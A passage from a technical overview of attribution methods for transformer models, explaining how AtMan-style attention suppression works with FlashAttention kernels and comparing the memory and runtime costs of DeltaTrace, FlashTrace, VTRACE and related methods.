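A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel from 2022, computes attention in small blocks and never stores the full matrix of scores. This might seem to rule out AtMan, which multiplies a column of that matrix. But each score is a product of a query and a key, so scaling the key has exactly the same effect:

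(1 − f) × (q · kᵢ) / √d = q · [(1 − f)kᵢ] / √d

The software can therefore multiply token *i*'s key by 1 − f in each layer before it calls the kernel. Suppressing similar tokens works the same way, with a different factor for each key. In models that normalize their keys, the scaling has to come after the normalization, which would otherwise undo it.

Additive suppression takes one more step. The software can append √d to every query, log(1 − f) to token *i*'s key and 0 to all other keys. After the division by the original √d, this adds exactly log(1 − f) to the scores in column *i*. Some kernels also accept a matrix to add to the scores, which is simpler.

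Attention knockout often blocks attention only between certain pairs of tokens. Changing a key affects every query that can attend to it, so this kind of knockout needs a kernel that accepts a custom mask. Many current models also share each key among several heads. This complicates interventions in selected heads but not AtMan, which uses the same factor in every head.

Fast kernels are a bigger obstacle for methods that read the attention weights, such as rollout, because these kernels never store the weights. Such methods have to recompute the weights or use a slower form of attention.

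### Recomputing activations to save memory

Gradient-based methods can save memory by storing only the input to each layer, then running the layer forward again to recover its activations when the backward pass reaches it. This adds about one forward pass in total. In the earlier example with 1,000 tokens, it reduces the attention weights held in memory at any one time from 2 GB to 64 MB.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method whose backward pass needs little memory. The method runs the model once on the original prompt and once with the tokens under study masked, then makes a single backward pass using the average slope between the two runs instead of the slope at one point. It recomputes activations one layer at a time and attention weights one block at a time, so its extra memory grows linearly with the length of the text. The computation for attention still grows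 with the square of the length.

On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds, or about 0.7 seconds per example. Memory use peaked at 18.8 GB. The model's parameters take about 16 GB of that at two bytes each, so the method itself needed less than 3 GB. Going backward through a model therefore need not double memory use, although Deiseroth and colleagues measured a doubling in 2023.

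A backward pass is also better suited to studying a model's internals. Achtibat and colleagues point out that it can compute attributions for the activations in all layers at once, whereas a perturbation method would have to perturb each layer separately.

### Long answers and reasoning traces

A gradient-based method can explain a whole answer with a single map by summing the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and running one backward pass. A separate map for each answer token requires one backward pass per token with a gradient-based method, but no extra forward passes with AtMan. For 576 image tokens and a 5,000-token response, AtMan needs 577 forward passes and the gradient-based method needs 5,000 backward passes, so perturbation can take less compute.

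Many attribution methods explain one token at a time and average the results, which makes them very slow on long responses. According to Pan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients can take over ten hours for a response of 5,000 tokens. Their method, FlashTrace, estimates how much each source token contributes to the model's internal vectors, without using gradients or perturbations. It treats all the target tokens as one group.

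FlashTrace is fast because it adds attention weights before multiplying. The contribution of a source token to a target token is an attention weight times a transformed value vector, and this vector is the same for every target token. If three target tokens attend to a source with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, FlashTrace adds the weights and multiplies the vector once by 0.6. For M target tokens, N tokens in total and vectors of length D, this reduces the work from M × N × D to N × (M + D).

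With a 100-token prompt and a 5,000-token response, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds. The fastest competing method, Information Flow Routes, took over 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues ran this test on a machine with five 80 GB GPUs.

The advantage depends on the length of the target. On questions about 2,048-token documents, FlashTrace took 3.6 seconds, Information Flow Routes took 5.1 and AttnLRP took 1.2. However, AttnLRP was much less accurate in that test.

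For a response with written reasoning, FlashTrace first traces the final answer back to the prompt and the reasoning. It then makes a second pass to trace the most important reasoning tokens back to the prompt. Each pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass. On MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require several steps, FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for a version that traced every reasoning token separately. The second pass barely changed the faithfulness scores on that dataset, so it may not always be worth the extra time.

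Liang and colleagues also timed FlashTrace on their 16 examples. It took 12.2 seconds in total, about the same as DeltaTrace, and used 21.5 GB of memory, slightly more than DeltaTrace.

VTRACE, the method that adds up all routes through the generated text, is also fast on vision-language models. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, it took a median of 0.24 seconds for one part of a response and 0.26 seconds for all generated tokens, because it builds its matrix of direct attributions once and reuses it. With about 3,000 tokens, it used 31 GB of memory and AttnLRP used 87 GB, though recomputing activations would probably have reduced AttnLRP's use considerably.

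None of these recent comparisons includes AtMan. If each forward pass took half a second, 577 passes would take nearly five minutes on one GPU without batching, about a thousand times as long as VTRACE takes.

Another option is to do most of the computation in advance. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* describes a method that learns to predict the effects of image regions from attention features, much as AT2 does for text. After training, it can explain a model's reasoning as the model generates it, without repeated perturbations or backward passes.
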